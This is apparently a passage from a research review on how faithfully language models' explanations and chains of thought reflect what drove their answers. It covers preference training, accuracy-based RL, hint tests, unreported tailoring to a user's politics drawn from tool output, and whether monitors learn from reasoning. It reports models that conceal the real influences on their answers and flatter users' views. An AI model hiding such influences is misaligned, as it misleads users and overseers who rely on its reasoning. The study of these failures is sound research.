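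An explanation counted as unfaithful if the model had depended on the forbidden information for its answer without admitting it. In the stereotype task, with the larger of two reward models and several answers per question, ordinary DPO raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 14.1% to 25.0%. With the added admissions, the share was 7.5%. Part of the improvement came from the model relying less on stereotypes, as the instruction had asked.

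The same method did almost nothing for the maths book. Ordinary DPO raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 27.2% to 33.9%, and with the admissions added the share was 35.2%. A variant that also used the correct answers to decide when to add an admission reduced it only to 32.5%. Both variants depend on knowing which information to remove, and in an ordinary conversation a developer rarely knows in advance what might improperly influence an answer.

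### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings another

Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three criteria can rank the same explanations differently. A model trained to do well on one criterion might therefore do no better on the others.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models of four to eight billion parameters. One group of tests tampers with the chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer, and checks how much the answer depends on them. For example, a test might insert a mistake or replace the steps with meaningless filler. Another test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether its answer changes.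 For each question, the researchers had a model write several chains of thought and scored them on one test. They then used the best and worst as the chosen and rejected answers in training, or trained on the best alone.

Training on a tampering test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning test improved the tampering scores in 47 of 55. The two kinds of faithfulness therefore tend to rise together, but the gains were small. On science questions, training on the most successful tampering test raised the unlearning score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training on the unlearning test itself raised it by only about 0.05.

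The tampering tests agreed less with each other. Training on one improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases (two-thirds), compared with about half expected by chance. Some have competing requirements. A model passes the inserted-mistake test if its answer changes when its reasoning changes, but it passes a paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same when the reasoning is only reworded. Training a model to be sensitive to its reasoning may also make it sensitive to wording. The study left out hint tests because their results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint, so it doesn't show whether Cheah and colleagues' reward would improve any of these scores.

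*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit. The researchers estimated how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer, did the same for its explanation, and compared the two rankings. In one example, a question about sailing, the words "sails" and "windy" mattered most for the answer. The best explanation relied on the same words, and the worst gave more weight to "calm seas". The researchers then used DPO to train the models to prefer the best of five explanations for each question over the worst. This made the rankings match more closely, even on other datasets, without making the models less accurate. But the improvement did not carry over to a different method of estimating the words' importance.

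A developer who announces that its model's explanations have become more faithful should therefore name the test.

### Training for accuracy

Training can make explanations less faithful even when it doesn't reward human approval. Many reasoning models learn from problems with known answers, where a program checks the final answer and nobody rates the reasoning. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied this training in a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone. As training went on, it became more accurate, but its reasoning generally became less consistent with its answers.

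Zhao and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" if its reasoning and the model's answer reach the same conclusion, as judged by another language model. They note that this is a weaker property than an accurate account of the computation. If the conclusions differ, the reasoning can't be the real basis for the answer, so the measure can reveal some unfaithful explanations. It can't certify faithful ones, because the model may have made up reasoning to fit its answer.

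The mismatch was easiest to see when the researchers started a model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture. Some models followed the false argument to its conclusion but still gave the correct answer. The models that best resisted this interference were also the least consistent, because they ignored what they had written.

One reason may be that these models hardly needed their reasoning. On a test of three-dimensional perception, suppressing the reasoning changed the accuracy of five trained models by at most 1.4 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. Rewarding such a model for its final answer does little to keep its reasoning consistent with that answer. Mathematics might be different, because a model often can't reach the answer without the written steps.

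When the model was rewarded only for correct answers that agreed with its reasoning, the two stayed consistent. But combining this reward with training on helpful and misleading captions taught the model to follow the helpful captions instead of judging for itself. The size of the decline is uncertain because results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

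This makes it harder to blame raters for unfaithful explanations. Commercial models are usually trained on both approval and correctness, and a decline in faithfulness could come from either. Cheah and colleagues also cite 2025 research by McMillan and others in which training on approval through RLHF improved faithfulness in certain settings. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would have to compare it with training on correctness, starting from the same model, as Wen and colleagues did for persuasiveness.

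### What reasoning models disclose

In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models by planting hints in their prompts. According to a summary by Zhao and colleagues, the models often used the hints to reach correct answers without mentioning them in their reasoning. The medical hint test described earlier found similar omissions in commercial models.

In that study, Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on their stated steps. For each step in a model's reasoning, they blacked out the corresponding part of the question and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They conclude that the reasoning was often unfaithful, but exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that did use every clue it cited could still answer correctly without one of them.

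These tests put the hint directly into the question. A model working as an agent also reads emails, documents and search results, any of which could influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with such material, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt also revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. This information appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, and was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails.

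Among answers that matched the user's preference, Gema and colleagues counted how many came with reasoning that stated an intention to tailor the answer. This is stricter than asking whether the reasoning mentions the preference at all. On all 15 models, the share was lower when the information came from a tool than from the user, and lower for raw material than for a summary. They also calculated how often a model matched the preference without stating that intention:

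unreported matches = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those that state the intention)

This rate was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for information from tools, depending on the model.

Some of these matches may be coincidences. Each preference had only two sides, so a model that took a side while ignoring the user would match the preference up to half the time. The match rates, pooled across the models, were 43% to 58%. If tool output influenced the models less than the user did, more of the matches in the tool cases would be accidental, and the models would have no tailoring to report. So the gap between tools and users may partly reflect a weaker influence, not just poorer disclosure. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position when it knew nothing about the user, but that doesn't show which way it would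 have leaned.

Instructing the models to attribute information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer did not reliably narrow the gap between tools and users. The gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models left more tailoring unreported when the information came from the user. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. The gap also suggests a limit to Cheah and colleagues' training, which used only insertions in the question itself. A model could learn to disclose a teacher's opinion in the question and still not disclose what it had read in an email.

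METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful in this sense. A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so it can use the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning. If a harder problem requires written steps, the model can't omit them as easily, and someone monitoring it could learn from them.

Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from eight of the models and score how much each answer had been adapted to the user, which allows a partial check of how informative the reasoning is. Given one transcript that matched the user's preference and one that didn't, it would score the matching one higher 71% to 73% of the time. Letting it also read the reasoning added only one or two points when the information about the preference came from the user, and made no detectable difference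 when it came from a tool. The reasoning was therefore only slightly informative here, but the questions asked for opinions and needed little working out, so this is weak evidence about difficult problems.

### Whether people prefer faithful explanations

If people preferred faithful explanations without being told which ones were faithful, training on approval would make models' explanations more faithful. To find out whether people do, researchers would have to measure the faithfulness of individual explanations by experiment and then have people rate them. No study seems to have both done this and compared groups of raters, although a few have come close.

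The closest study is by Chen and colleagues, who found that plausible explanations were no better than others at helping people predict a model's other answers. The correlation between plausibility and this predictive value was only 0.012. Random rating can't fully explain the result, because the raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388. The raters shared a preference that a reward model could have learned, but that preference did not favour explanations that helped people predict the model's answers. Helping people predict a model's answers is related to faithfulness but is not the same thing.

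Raters who favour correct answers would not indirectly reward faithfulness either, at least by the measure Admoni and colleagues used. They found that explanations matched the basis of the answer about as closely when the answer was correct as when it was wrong.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) offers a more hopeful result. It measured faithfulness by intervening on models' internal activity and found that faithfulness rose with plausibility. But the sample was small, and GPT-4o, not people, judged plausibility. Larger models also tended to do better on both measures, which could produce the correlation even if no reader preferred the more faithful of two explanations by the same model.

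Only one of these studies compared groups of people. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) asked five researchers in explainable AI and five non-experts to rate explanations from three methods, one of which was designed to be faithful. Both groups found that method the most convincing. The experts gave it 3.44 on average and the next best method 2.28, a gap more than twice as large as the non-experts', who gave them 2.70 and 2.22. Experts may be better at recognizing faithful explanations, but the favoured method's explanations were also much longer, and with five people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

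Researchers have seldom looked for such differences. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes evaluations of plausibility for ignoring raters' expertise and overlooking that more than one explanation can be valid.

Cheah and colleagues' method could provide the materials for a better study. Researchers could take questions on which a teacher's suggestion changed the model's answer and others on which it didn't, and write two explanations for each answer, only one of which mentions the suggestion. Groups of raters from different countries and professions would then choose between them. If a group always preferred the explanation that left out the suggestion, it would be rewarding a style, and training on its choices would teach models to conceal such influences. A group would be rewarding faithfulness if it preferred the mention only when the suggestion had changed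 the answer. Its members might recognize those cases by noticing that the model's answer matched the teacher's.
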